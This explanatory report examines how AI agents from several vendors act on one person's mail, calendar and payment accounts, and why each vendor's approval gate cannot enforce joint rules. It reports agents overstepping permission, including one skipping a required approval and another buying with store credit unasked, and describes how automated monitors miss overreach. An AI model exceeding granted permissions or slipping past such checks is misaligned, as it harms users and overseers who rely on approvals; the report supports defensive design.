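# Oversight of AI agents from different vendors acting on one person's accounts

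## Agents, accounts and permissions

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in several steps, for a person. Unlike a chatbot, which can only draft a reply to an email, an agent can send the reply if it has access to the mailbox. The mailbox's owner may well give that access to three agents from three companies, and give the same agents access to a calendar, a bank account or a shop account. Each company that supplies an agent (the agent vendor) runs some system for checking that agent's actions, but does not check other vendors' agents. The company that holds the account (the account provider, such as a mail service, a bank or a shop) often cannot tell that several agents are using it. Oversight across vendors would let a person see, limit and stop what all of her agents do together.

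Agents differ from older software in how the next step is chosen. An ordinary program follows rules that its developer wrote, and a person steers it with clicks, each of which leaves a fairly clear record of what she wanted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, points out that an agent's instruction may be a scanned invoice with a voice message, or a forwarded email thread. The model has to infer from it what the person has allowed. The same instruction can also lead to different actions on different days.

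A language model cannot read or change a mailbox by itself. The software around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model outputs a request to use one of these tools with the inputs filled in, known as a tool call, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. Finding a time for lunch with a friend and inviting him might take three tool calls: read the calendar, search the mail for his address, and create the event. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. It listed 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

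### Maya and her three agents

One invented user will serve as the example throughout. Maya has three agents, from three vendors:

| Agent | What it does | How it gets in | Can it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Handles mail and calendar | A connector, which links the agent to the account provider's service | No |
| B | Works websites through their pages, clicking and typing as a person would (a browser agent) | The browser in which Maya has already logged in | Yes |
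| C | Shops | A stored payment card | Yes |

Maya's limit is $600 a month, and $250 is already spent, which leaves $350 for B and C to share. This is a joint limit, a rule on what all of a person's agents may do together.

The same arrangement could arise at a bank. Curtis (2026), in *Your AI Agents Have No Badge, No Boss, and No Audit Trail*, describes a customer with an accounting agent that sorts transactions, a payments agent that pays bills, an investment agent that rebalances a portfolio and a tax agent that collects statements once a year. All four come from different vendors and work in parallel on the customer's account. Curtis, a security executive, presents this situation as coming but offers no measurements, so the essay serves only as an illustration. It is useful for its list of permissions that such a customer would want: the accounting agent may read the account but not move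 money, the payments agent has a daily cap, and the investment agent loses its authority if the customer's risk profile changes. Curtis argues that banks' systems for identifying customers have no standard place to record any of these permissions.

### How many agents people use at once

We found no survey that measures how many people, like Maya, use agents with access to their accounts. Consumer surveys still measure chatbot use. The closest figures come from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily.

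Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* suggests that many chatbot users use more than one. ChatGPT reached 44 percent of adults, Gemini 24, Copilot 17 and Meta AI 14, with smaller shares for Grok, Claude and Character.ai. The seven shares add up to 116 percent, but only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user must have used a little over two.

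Fortune (2026), citing data from the analytics firm Apptopia, reported a lower figure the same month, with one AI user in five using more than one app. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a fifth of users could raise the average above two only by using nearly every chatbot on Pew's list. They probably measure different things, since Pew asked about any use and Apptopia's figure concerns apps. Either way, using two chatbots does not mean giving two agents access to a mailbox.

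Counts of agents exist for organisations, but they come from companies that sell integration software. Salesforce surveyed 1,050 enterprise IT leaders and found an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of which worked in isolation from the rest. The respondents expected 20 by 2027, according to CIO Dive. Jitterbit, a rival vendor, puts the average at 28, based on a survey of more than 1,500 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK and Brazil that it describes in *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*. That figure appears to cover only businesses that had already deployed agents. Jitterbit's average is more than twice Salesforce's, and I would not rely on either.

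 Neither survey counts the agents that act on one person's accounts, or the vendors behind them.

### One OAuth grant, from consent screen to request

The oldest way to let software into an account is to hand over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The outside company has to store the password, often in readable form, and gets access to the whole account with no end date. The owner cannot shut out one company without changing the password, which shuts out all of them. A break-in at any of these companies exposes everything the password protects.

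OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with a token, "a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". The scope is the kind of access allowed, such as reading files. An authorization server issues the token after the owner agrees. The account provider may run that server itself or have another company run it.

Suppose that Maya connects agent A to her calendar. The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which adapts OAuth for agents.

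1. Agent A's software sends the calendar service a request without a token. The service refuses it, and the refusal tells the software where to find the authorization server and, usually, which scopes to ask for.
2. The software identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID and opens Maya's browser at that server's page. Maya logs in there, so agent A's vendor never receives her password.
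3. A consent screen shows Maya what agent A is asking for, and she agrees. Her agreement is the grant: a standing permission for this agent to use this account.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to agent A with a code.
5. The software trades the code for an access token. It also proves that it is the same software that started the exchange, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
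6. From then on the software attaches the token to every request. The calendar service checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this service, and that its scope covers the request.

(Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the intermediate credential that the software trades for a token. Here that is the code.)

Access tokens expire, often long before the grant does, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens without asking Maya again. If she approved agent A's access in March, the agent can still have access in October. If the agent later needs more than the scope allows, the service rejects the request and specifies the missing scope, and the software can send Maya through the consent step again.

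A scope limits only the kind of access, though Maya might expect it to limit more. An agent with permission to create calendar events can create one or four hundred. The grant also applies to only one piece of software and one service, so it does not cover agents B and C.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

An agent vendor can write its own link to each service's programming interface. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) saves much of that work by giving agents and services a common format for listing and calling tools. A service, or someone else on its behalf, runs an MCP server that offers the tools, and the agent's software contains an MCP client that calls them. Users mostly see this as a "connector". Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of the 30 agents they examined. According to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main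 developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. This indicates heavy use by developers but does not measure the number of users.

A connector may not follow the sequence above. Authorization is optional in Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a server that runs as a local program on Maya's computer is supposed to take its credentials from that computer instead. If a third party runs the MCP server, that server must also log in to the mail service on Maya's behalf. South noted in October 2025 that this step often relied on custom arrangements. The mail service may then deal only with the third party.

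### Sessions, stored credentials and devices

Agent B does not need its own token because it drives Maya's browser. When Maya logs in to a shop, the site stores a small file called a cookie in her browser, which sends it back with each later request. Agent B's requests therefore carry Maya's cookie, and the shop treats them as hers. This is called impersonation, which means that the agent acts with the person's own login or session, so the account provider cannot tell the two apart. South writes that such agents entirely bypass the controls built into programming interfaces, and that telling their actions from the user's is nearly impossible. The alternative is delegation, in which the credential names both the person and the agent. Because there is no consent screen, no scope limits agent B, and it can do anything Maya can do on the site unless its vendor or the site prevents it.

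An agent that stores a password has all the problems on Hardt's list. Agent C's stored card has similar problems. An ordinary card number works at any shop that accepts the card, for any amount the bank will approve, so it doesn't hold the agent to Maya's $600 limit.

An agent that controls the device has the widest access. Staufer and colleagues include agents that run directly on a phone or desktop computer. Such an agent can read the screen and tap or type, so it can use every app that Maya has left logged in, including apps that offer no connector. It may also be able to read the one-time codes that banks send by text message to confirm that the customer is present.

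These routes can overlap. An MCP connector can operate a browser, in which case the token controls access to the browser tool, but the agent still uses websites through Maya's own session. So the word "connector" on a settings page isn't enough to determine which kind of access an agent has.

### A grant is not an approval

Maya gives a grant once, and it covers every later action within its scope, whereas an approval covers a single action that the agent is about to take. An approval gate is the component that allows the action, refuses it or asks Maya first, and today it usually belongs to the agent vendor. If agent A has permission to send mail, its vendor decides whether Maya sees each message before it goes out. The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the design of that step to whoever builds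 the application.

The vendor's gate matters more for agents B and C, because no scoped grant limits what they can do. The only other checks between the model's decision and the purchase are those that a shop or a bank applies to every customer.

Refusing an action does not revoke the agent's permission. If Maya stops agent A from sending one email, its token stays valid and its next request can go through. The mail service also cannot determine from the token whether Maya read the message first, because requests she approved and requests she never saw can arrive with the same token.

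## How one vendor's approval system works and what it cannot see

Maya tells agent A, "Let the landlord know I can make Thursday's viewing." Agent A searches her mail and finds the thread, and the model outputs a tool call with the landlord's address and a short reply. The call has to pass vendor A's approval gate before the email is sent.

### From proposed action to log entry

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such gate in unusual detail. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its programming agent, so the risky actions are commands and file deletions rather than emails, but the same order of events applies to email. In an October 22 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

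1. The model proposes a tool call. It has the whole conversation to go on, including everything its tools have returned so far.
2. The surrounding software compares the call with stored rules. In Claude Code, reading and searching files needs no further review, and neither do edits inside the project folder or most actions that the user has chosen always to allow. This step uses the tool's name, its inputs and the user's settings.
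3. A reviewing model judges whatever the rules did not settle. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and any call it flags gets a slower second look. Apart from its own instructions, the reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Where a product has no automated review, the person decides, based on what the prompt displays.
4. If the answer is yes, the software carries out the call. If it is no, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and turns to the person.
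5. The vendor logs the call. For Codex, the programming agent of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that the company keeps such logs as an audit trail.

Anthropic deliberately gives the reviewing model in step 3 less information than the agent has. It removes the agent's own text so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them, inside a web page or a file. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a value came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up, and the reviewer receives the same request either way.

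Anthropic tested the two passes on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first pass wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and the second reduced this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instructions as consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared work.

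A Codex agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limits on files and network access, and needs approval only to step outside it. OpenAI says a separate agent reviews each request by weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this happens only while approvals are switched on, so nothing is reviewed if the user sets them to "never".

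Matching a call to a rule (step 2) is hard because people think about an action's consequences, while tools have technical names. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents software that uses a language model to read each tool's description and sort it into categories such as spending, sending or deleting. On 100 tools that were new to the model, its action labels exactly matched those of human annotators for 69 percent. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the software failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have covered. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower.

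None of these steps takes into account what agent B or agent C has done. Agent A may find traces of their work in the account, for example when it reads a message that B left in the mailbox. But in Anthropic's design the reviewing model never receives tool results, so those traces don't reach it.

### Complete mediation, but for one agent

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles that security engineers still use. One is complete mediation: "every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted in *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). Here the object is Maya's mailbox, and an access is any request to read or change it, whoever makes it.

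Vendor A's approval gate applies to agent A, not to the mailbox, so even if it works perfectly, it checks only agent A's access. Agent B reaches the same mailbox through Maya's browser and goes through vendor B's gate, if vendor B has one.

Checking even one agent completely takes work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), points out that a single action may have effects in other tools, in agents that the first agent delegates to, and in outside services. Anthropic handles one such case, in which Claude Code gives part of a task to a second agent (a subagent). The subagent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so anything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's reviewing model therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still clear that the task was the agent's own idea, and checks the subagent's full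 history of actions before the results come back. Anthropic can do this because both agents run in its own software, whereas another company holds Agent B's history.

If all three of Maya's vendors ran flawless gates, some gate would check every access by every agent, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for. But each gate would check only against its own vendor's rules and records, which is not enough to enforce some of the rules Maya might want.

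### Two histories that look the same

Agent C is about to buy a $200 coat, and Maya had $350 left this month for B and C together. If agent B has spent none of it, the coat is within the limit. If B spent $200 of it on a chair this morning, the coat would bring the new spending to $400, which is $50 over the limit. Vendor C's gate holds the same information in both cases: Maya's instruction, the proposed purchase, and the log of what C has done. It will therefore make the same decision in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

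The general form takes only a few symbols. Let *h* be the joint history, meaning everything that Maya and her agents have done so far, in order. Let *v*(*h*) be one vendor's view, the part of *h* that its gate can use. The gate is some procedure *d* that turns the view and a proposed action *a* into a decision, *d*(*v*(*h*), *a*). A joint rule *R*(*h*, *a*) permits or forbids the action in light of the whole history. Now suppose that there are two histories, *h*₁ and *h*₂, such that

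- *v*(*h*₁) = *v*(*h*₂), and
- *R*(*h*₁, *a*) permits the action while *R*(*h*₂, *a*) forbids it.

Since the inputs to *d* are identical, so is its decision, and that decision breaks with *R* after one of the two histories.

This result holds whether the procedure *d* is a list of rules or the best reviewing model anyone ever trains. Randomizing the decision doesn't change it. A gate that permits the coat with probability *p* errs with probability 1 − *p* after the first history and *p* after the second. These probabilities add up to one, so they cannot both be below a half.

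A gate's third option is to ask Maya. The argument doesn't rule this out, because Maya is the one party who may remember the chair. But vendor C can include only its own information in the prompt, so the prompt mentions the $200 coat and not the chair. If B bought the chair overnight on a standing instruction, she may not know about it. Asking her therefore helps only if she knows about the chair and remembers it when she answers.

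The objection I take most seriously is that a gate can be safe in both cases without being right in both. If Maya gave B and C $175 each, the two gates would keep her under $600 without sharing information. They would also block the coat in the month when B bought nothing, although her rule allows it. Many people would accept that for spending, but it is a stricter rule than the one Maya set, and some joint rules can't be divided into shares. For example, "Only one of you replies to the landlord" can be split between A and B only by barring one of them from replying.

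### Reading the account before acting

The obvious fix is to have vendor C's software read the transactions on Maya's card before C pays, so that it could find the $200 chair and stop the coat purchase. In the notation above, the gate's decision could then depend on *s*(*h*), the state of the account at that moment, as well as *v*(*h*). The argument would then apply only where two histories have the same *v*(*h*) and the same *s*(*h*) but the rule still treats them differently.

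Many rules can still be enforced this way. A limit on total spending, for example, can be checked without knowing who spent the money, as long as B paid with the same card and the bank already lists the charge. If B used a gift balance stored at the shop, the card's transactions would not include the chair.

Rules that depend on who did something are harder to enforce. Suppose Maya's agents may delete calendar events that an agent created, but never one that she entered herself. She asks agent A to clear Thursday afternoon, and there is a three o'clock entry reading "Dentist". Maya may have typed it, or agent B may have, working in her browser under her login. The calendar service may store exactly the same event in both cases, with Maya as its creator. If it does, agent A's gate cannot tell from the calendar who made the entry. It can tell only if the calendar service also records which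 agent made the entry and lets the gate read that record.

Rules about where information came from have the same problem. Maya might forbid her agents to email anything copied from her bank's website. Suppose a note in her files contains an account number. Agent B may have copied it from the website, or Maya may have typed it in from a letter. The digits are the same either way, so the system can't tell from them whether the rule applies.

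Anthropic's published design withholds tool results from the reviewing model, so the model would not receive an account balance that the agent had looked up. The gate's own software would have to fetch it. This looks feasible, because a single number fetched by fixed code carries much less risk of hostile instructions than a web page does. But the vendor would then need permission to read accounts that its agent may have no other reason to access. If three vendors did this for every account, each would learn a great deal about Maya.

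An account can also change between the check and the action. For example, C reads that $350 is left, B pays for the chair, and then C pays for the coat. Zhou and Zhang describe similar cases within a single task, such as a message still queued after the recipient's details have changed, or a retry of an operation that may have already gone through. ZTAC, one of the systems they survey, identifies exactly which object an action will touch before deciding whether to allow it, then checks at the moment of use that the action reaches that object. Another, Bounded Agents, keeps a session's history and budget so that it can refuse forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes, among other things, that the system admits actions one at a time, but two vendors' gates have no common queue, so they can admit actions at the same time.

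Research on checks that depend on earlier actions is well advanced. Zhou and Zhang report on systems that match patterns across graphs of agent interactions or verify the order of events across several tool calls. They say these methods work for actions "when the monitor observes them", but vendor A's monitor does not observe agent B's actions.

### What users could set in five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines what a person could configure in five agents from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael and Roesner tested the agents in late May and early June 2026 and repeated some checks into July. For each agent, they set up a clean environment and a fresh account, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and asked the agent to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under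 each available setting, then withdrew the permission to see whether access really ended.

| Product | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| ChatGPT, chat | Yes or no to each action as it came up | No way to approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
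| Claude Cowork, desktop agent | Access to folders, session by session | An old session kept its access when reopened, and the app offered no way to withdraw it |
| Codex, desktop agent | Whether a reviewing model decides; off by default | The choice covered every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT agent mode, remote browser | Nothing | It opened Gmail without asking |

The first row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on approval prompts. Michael and Roesner found a marker in the browser's log indicating that the draft needed no approval. When they asked Claude about it, Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. A draft does little harm by itself, but the setting was supposed to trigger a prompt, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

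In chat, ChatGPT asked about every action that fell under a permission. In agent mode, it used a remote browser with no permissions to set, so it could take actions without asking that would have required approval in chat. Users who expected the two modes to work the same way would have been wrong.

All of this describes products as they were around midyear. Anthropic's October update changes the default for new sessions, and the review that Michael and Roesner found may no longer be hidden. According to Anthropic's guide to its Chrome browser agent, users can also approve actions manually, let automated checks decide, or skip all approvals, in which case nothing checks the agent's actions automatically. *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* states that Claude is designed to check with the user before it books or buys anything, but this does not cover purchases that another vendor's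 agent makes on the same card.

Each setting in the table governs only one product, so Maya could block deletion in one and forget that another still allows it. Organisations get somewhat more central control, since Anthropic lets an administrator restrict a connector's actions for all members, but this covers only Claude. The account provider's own permissions still apply.

Researchers have proposed much more than the companies have shipped. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users, not only the vendor, influence what an agent may do. Twelve try to spare people the work of writing rules, eleven express their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce rules predictably, without letting a language model decide, but no system does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while the commercial products mostly allowed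 this.

The assumptions behind these 21 systems matter more for Maya. Most of the systems guard against an agent that isn't malicious but makes mistakes or follows instructions planted by an attacker. Six name no adversary. Michael and Roesner found only one proposal, GuardAgent, that addresses malicious users where several users or agents are involved, and only one, GAAP, that treats the agent's vendor as untrusted, because the user loses control of private data once it is sent to the vendor's servers. Neither closely matches Maya's situation, in which all three agents work for her, none is malicious, and the trouble comes from what they do in combination. The walkthroughs don't cover that situation either, because Michael and Roesner tested each agent separately.

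### How people answer approval prompts

If the approval system lacks some of the relevant context, a careful person could supply it. This depends heavily on how carefully people read approval prompts.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026; the figure in an earlier post was 93 percent. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. A plan may be easier to judge than one command among dozens.

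Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published this to justify making automated review the default, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so I would not read 13.6 percent as the rate for people guarding their own files. The low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since they were the same throughout.

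People outside software did better in Yan's study, though not well. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the participant's task required. Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

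| Design | Prompts per person | Share of the 7 excess actions blocked | Approval rate when a prompt asked about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model passes on the doubtful ones | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The reviewing model in the second design flagged all seven excess actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. In the third design, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring most decisions until the prompt appeared, when they were more willing to say yes. Those who chose "never" received no prompt, so the remaining participants were more permissive, which inflates the 66.8 percent. Even so, the group as a whole blocked the least. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

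The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most, which fatigue alone doesn't explain. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Yan's prompts also described each action in everyday words, including the amount or the recipient, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. It is unclear from the two studies whether the wording or the shorter session made the difference.

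Outside experiments, many people stop answering permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. Before testing a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny, but the answers are consistent with Anthropic's figure.

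Experience seems to change how people supervise agents, as well as how much. New users use full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of Claude Code sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent, according to Anthropic findings reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of checking each step, they watch and step in, which can be sensible when there is one agent to watch, but Maya has three, in three different apps.

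In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.0 percent said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or vendor, and 69.2 percent said they were less likely to grant one for deleting files. If agent A has never caused her a problem, Maya may therefore approve its requests without checking them closely, even when one of them is risky because of something agent B did.

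Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare ways of involving the user, from plain prompts to assistance by another model. They tested six designs in three scenarios, and no design was best in all three. User input considerably improved security and privacy, and help from a model could reduce the user's mental effort. But the users were simulated, using three kinds of responder. Janus can therefore indicate how much harm fatigue would do if people behaved in a given way. Evidence of how people actually behave has to come from studies like Yan's and Anthropic's.

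None of these studies tested one person receiving prompts from several vendors. South expects that people will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply and will approve them by reflex, but this is a forecast. If the decline that Anthropic measured depends on the total number of prompts, three agents that each ask Maya twenty questions in an afternoon would take her past fifty. Each vendor's log would show only twenty, so each vendor could conclude that she was still fresh.

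## Failures that arise from the combined actions of several agents

Even if all three vendors' gates work as designed and Maya reads every prompt carefully, her agents can still overspend her budget or send a private detail to her landlord, because each gate checks one action using one vendor's information. In every Maya case below, each action falls within the agent's grant and passes its vendor's gate, and Maya would have allowed it based on the facts she had.

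Database engineers ran into some of these failures decades ago, when many programs first shared one set of records. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson et al., 1995) calls a run of several programs serializable if it is equivalent to running them one at a time in some order. This gives a test for Maya's agents. If running them one at a time could not have produced the result in any order, the overlap in time caused it. But making the agents take turns is not enough if some order could have ended just as badly.

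### Two purchases against one limit

Maya lets vendors B and C read the transactions on her card, so that their gates can enforce her $600 limit.

1. At 10:00 vendor B's gate reads the transactions. It finds $250 spent this month, which leaves $350.
2. At 10:01 vendor C's gate does the same and also finds $350.
3. At 10:02 agent B pays $200 for a chair. Its gate allows this, because $200 is less than $350.
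4. At 10:03 agent C pays $200 for a coat, and its gate allows this for the same reason.

Spending for the month ends at $650. If the agents had acted one after the other, the second gate would have blocked the second charge because only $150 was left, and spending would have ended at $450. The risk lasts far longer than the three minutes in this example if the bank takes hours or days to list the first charge.

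The possible overspend grows with the number of agents that can buy. Let *L* be the limit, *s* the amount already spent and *n* the number of buying agents. If each gate counts its own agent's purchases but not the others', every agent can spend up to *L* − *s*. The total can then reach *s* + *n*(*L* − *s*), which exceeds the limit by (*n* − 1)(*L* − *s*). Maya could overspend by $350 with two buying agents and by $700 with three.

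Database engineers call this kind of failure write skew. Two programs read the same data, each finds its own change safe, and each changes a different part, so that together they break a rule that neither would break alone. *Seeing is Believing* (2016), a paper on database consistency, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share a checking account and a savings account with $30 in each. Each checks that the combined total is more than $40 and then makes a withdrawal without knowing about the other's, which gets them into trouble with the bank.

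Locking each record while a program changes it doesn't help. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) explains why with a hospital rota. Two programs each check that two doctors are on call, and each takes a different one off. The changes affect different rows, so the locks don't conflict, and the hospital is left with no doctor on call. Maya's bank can likewise process the chair and the coat one at a time without any error, because each is a new line on her statement. Berenson and colleagues describe an almost identical case, in which a set of tasks must not total more than eight hours. Two programs each find seven hours of tasks and add a one-hour task, which brings the total to nine.

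A gate could close this gap by setting the money aside when it checks, if both vendors draw on the same reserve. Asking Maya is less reliable, since both prompts could correctly show that $350 was left.

Purchases that don't use the card would still escape both gates. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a user of the assistant Instinct says that it sends her an approval link before any card payment, but it bought her a bikini with store credit without her approval. This case involved only one agent, and the gate that failed was its own vendor's.

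### A ticket for the wrong day

Maya has a meeting in Boston on Wednesday and asks agent B to book the train.

1. B opens her calendar in the browser, finds the meeting on Wednesday and compares trains.
2. B asks Maya to approve a non-refundable Wednesday ticket, and she does.
3. While B fills in the booking form, the organiser emails to propose Thursday. Maya has told agent A to accept any change that fits her calendar, so A accepts and moves the meeting.
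4. B pays for the Wednesday ticket.

B acted on a stale read, a value that had changed since B read it. Khan (2026) constructs a very similar case in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. One agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. During the few seconds this takes, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th. Khan splits an agent's work into reading, generating and writing. The long generating phase distinguishes agents from database programs, because the model may take seconds or minutes to produce its next step, and normally nothing prevents the data it has read from changing in the meantime.

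An agent can also reuse the old value in a later task. A model works from the text of its conversation so far, which still contains what it read an hour ago, even if the calendar has since changed. If Maya asks B on Tuesday evening to book a hotel near the meeting, B may use the same old date unless its software makes it read the calendar again.

Khan measured stale reads in 300 sessions with GPT-4o, now an old model. Stale reads appeared in 1 percent of sessions on one kind of task, 35 percent on another and 100 percent on a third. Khan engineered the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to test the detector, so the figures show that the rate depends strongly on the task but can't be used to estimate how often stale reads happen in practice.

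Having the agents take turns might not have prevented Maya's wasted ticket. If B had finished booking before the organiser's email arrived, she would still have had a Wednesday ticket and a Thursday meeting. The outcome is therefore serializable, and a test that compares outcomes with one-at-a-time runs would pass it. The test would fail the same outcome if A also checked for tickets before moving a meeting, but looked before B paid and found none. With B first, A would have found the ticket and asked Maya what to do, and with A first, B would have booked Thursday, so neither order leaves her with a wasted ticket that nobody asked her about. Since taking turns is not enough, A also has to look for plans that depend on the meeting, or B has to check the date again just before paying.

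### Saving over another agent's change

Agents A and B both read a document in which Maya keeps notes on her flat search. B adds three listings and saves. A then adds the landlord's phone number to the copy it read earlier and saves the whole document, which erases B's listings. Maya had asked for both edits, and neither agent deleted anything on purpose.

This is a lost update. In Berenson and colleagues' example, two programs read the value 100. One adds 20 and saves 120, and the other adds 30 to the 100 it read and saves 130, although the correct total is 150. We use their shorthand below to make the three database failures easier to compare, with r meaning that an agent reads something and w that it changes or creates something.

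| Failure | Order of events | In Maya's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Stale read | rB[x], wA[x], wB[y] | x is the meeting's date, y is the ticket |
| Lost update | rA[x], rB[x], wB[x], wA[x] | x is the document |
| Write skew | rB[x, y], rC[x, y], wB[x], wC[y] | x and y are the amounts spent by B and C |

In every row, one agent changes something that another has read and still relies on. A database that blocks such changes prevents all three failures. For Maya's budget, it would also have to block additions, since locking the charges already on the card does not stop an agent from adding a new one. The drawback is that agents may have to wait for each other. If B locked the meeting when it read the calendar, A could not move the meeting until B had finished with the train.

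*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, for lost updates, in which a write erases a newer edit. Each test changed a file after the agent had read it and before the agent wrote to it. In some runs, a script replaced the model and always attempted the write, to test whether the software itself would block it. Only Claude Code's built-in write tool refused to overwrite the newer version. When the write went through the command line, all three products lost the newer edit.

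When a real model chose the actions, the newer edit survived in all 69 valid runs. In another 12, the write never completed. The model either reread the file before saving or added its text to the end. This is encouraging, but it depends on how the model tends to behave. Even if the runs are comparable, zero losses in 69 runs is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 4 percent.

Khan got the opposite result in an earlier paper, *S-Bus* (2026). Four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, in storage that kept only the last version, and edits disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. Timing probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues finished their change before the agent wrote, so the agent could find it by checking again, whereas agents that write simultaneously may check again and find nothing new. Khan later reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent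 application from ByteDance, by running the project's own test for a reported bug, so the problem also occurs in released software.

### Two faithful agents and a wrong result

Maya might try to stop her agents from interfering with each other by giving each one different things to change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which this would not have helped. The agents worked on a Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs many programs across a group of servers. A bad update had left three services on a faulty version. A repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the right version, while a release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, geo, using the same version as the original.

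1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three on the faulty version.
2. The release agent reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one.
3. The release agent creates the trial copy with that version.
4. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the faulty version and would have gone live at the next release. If the repair agent had gone first, the trial copy would have received the right version, and if the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found and fixed all four faulty services. The repair agent's final check did list the new copy, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. The mistake came from what the two agents had read, as they never changed the same thing.

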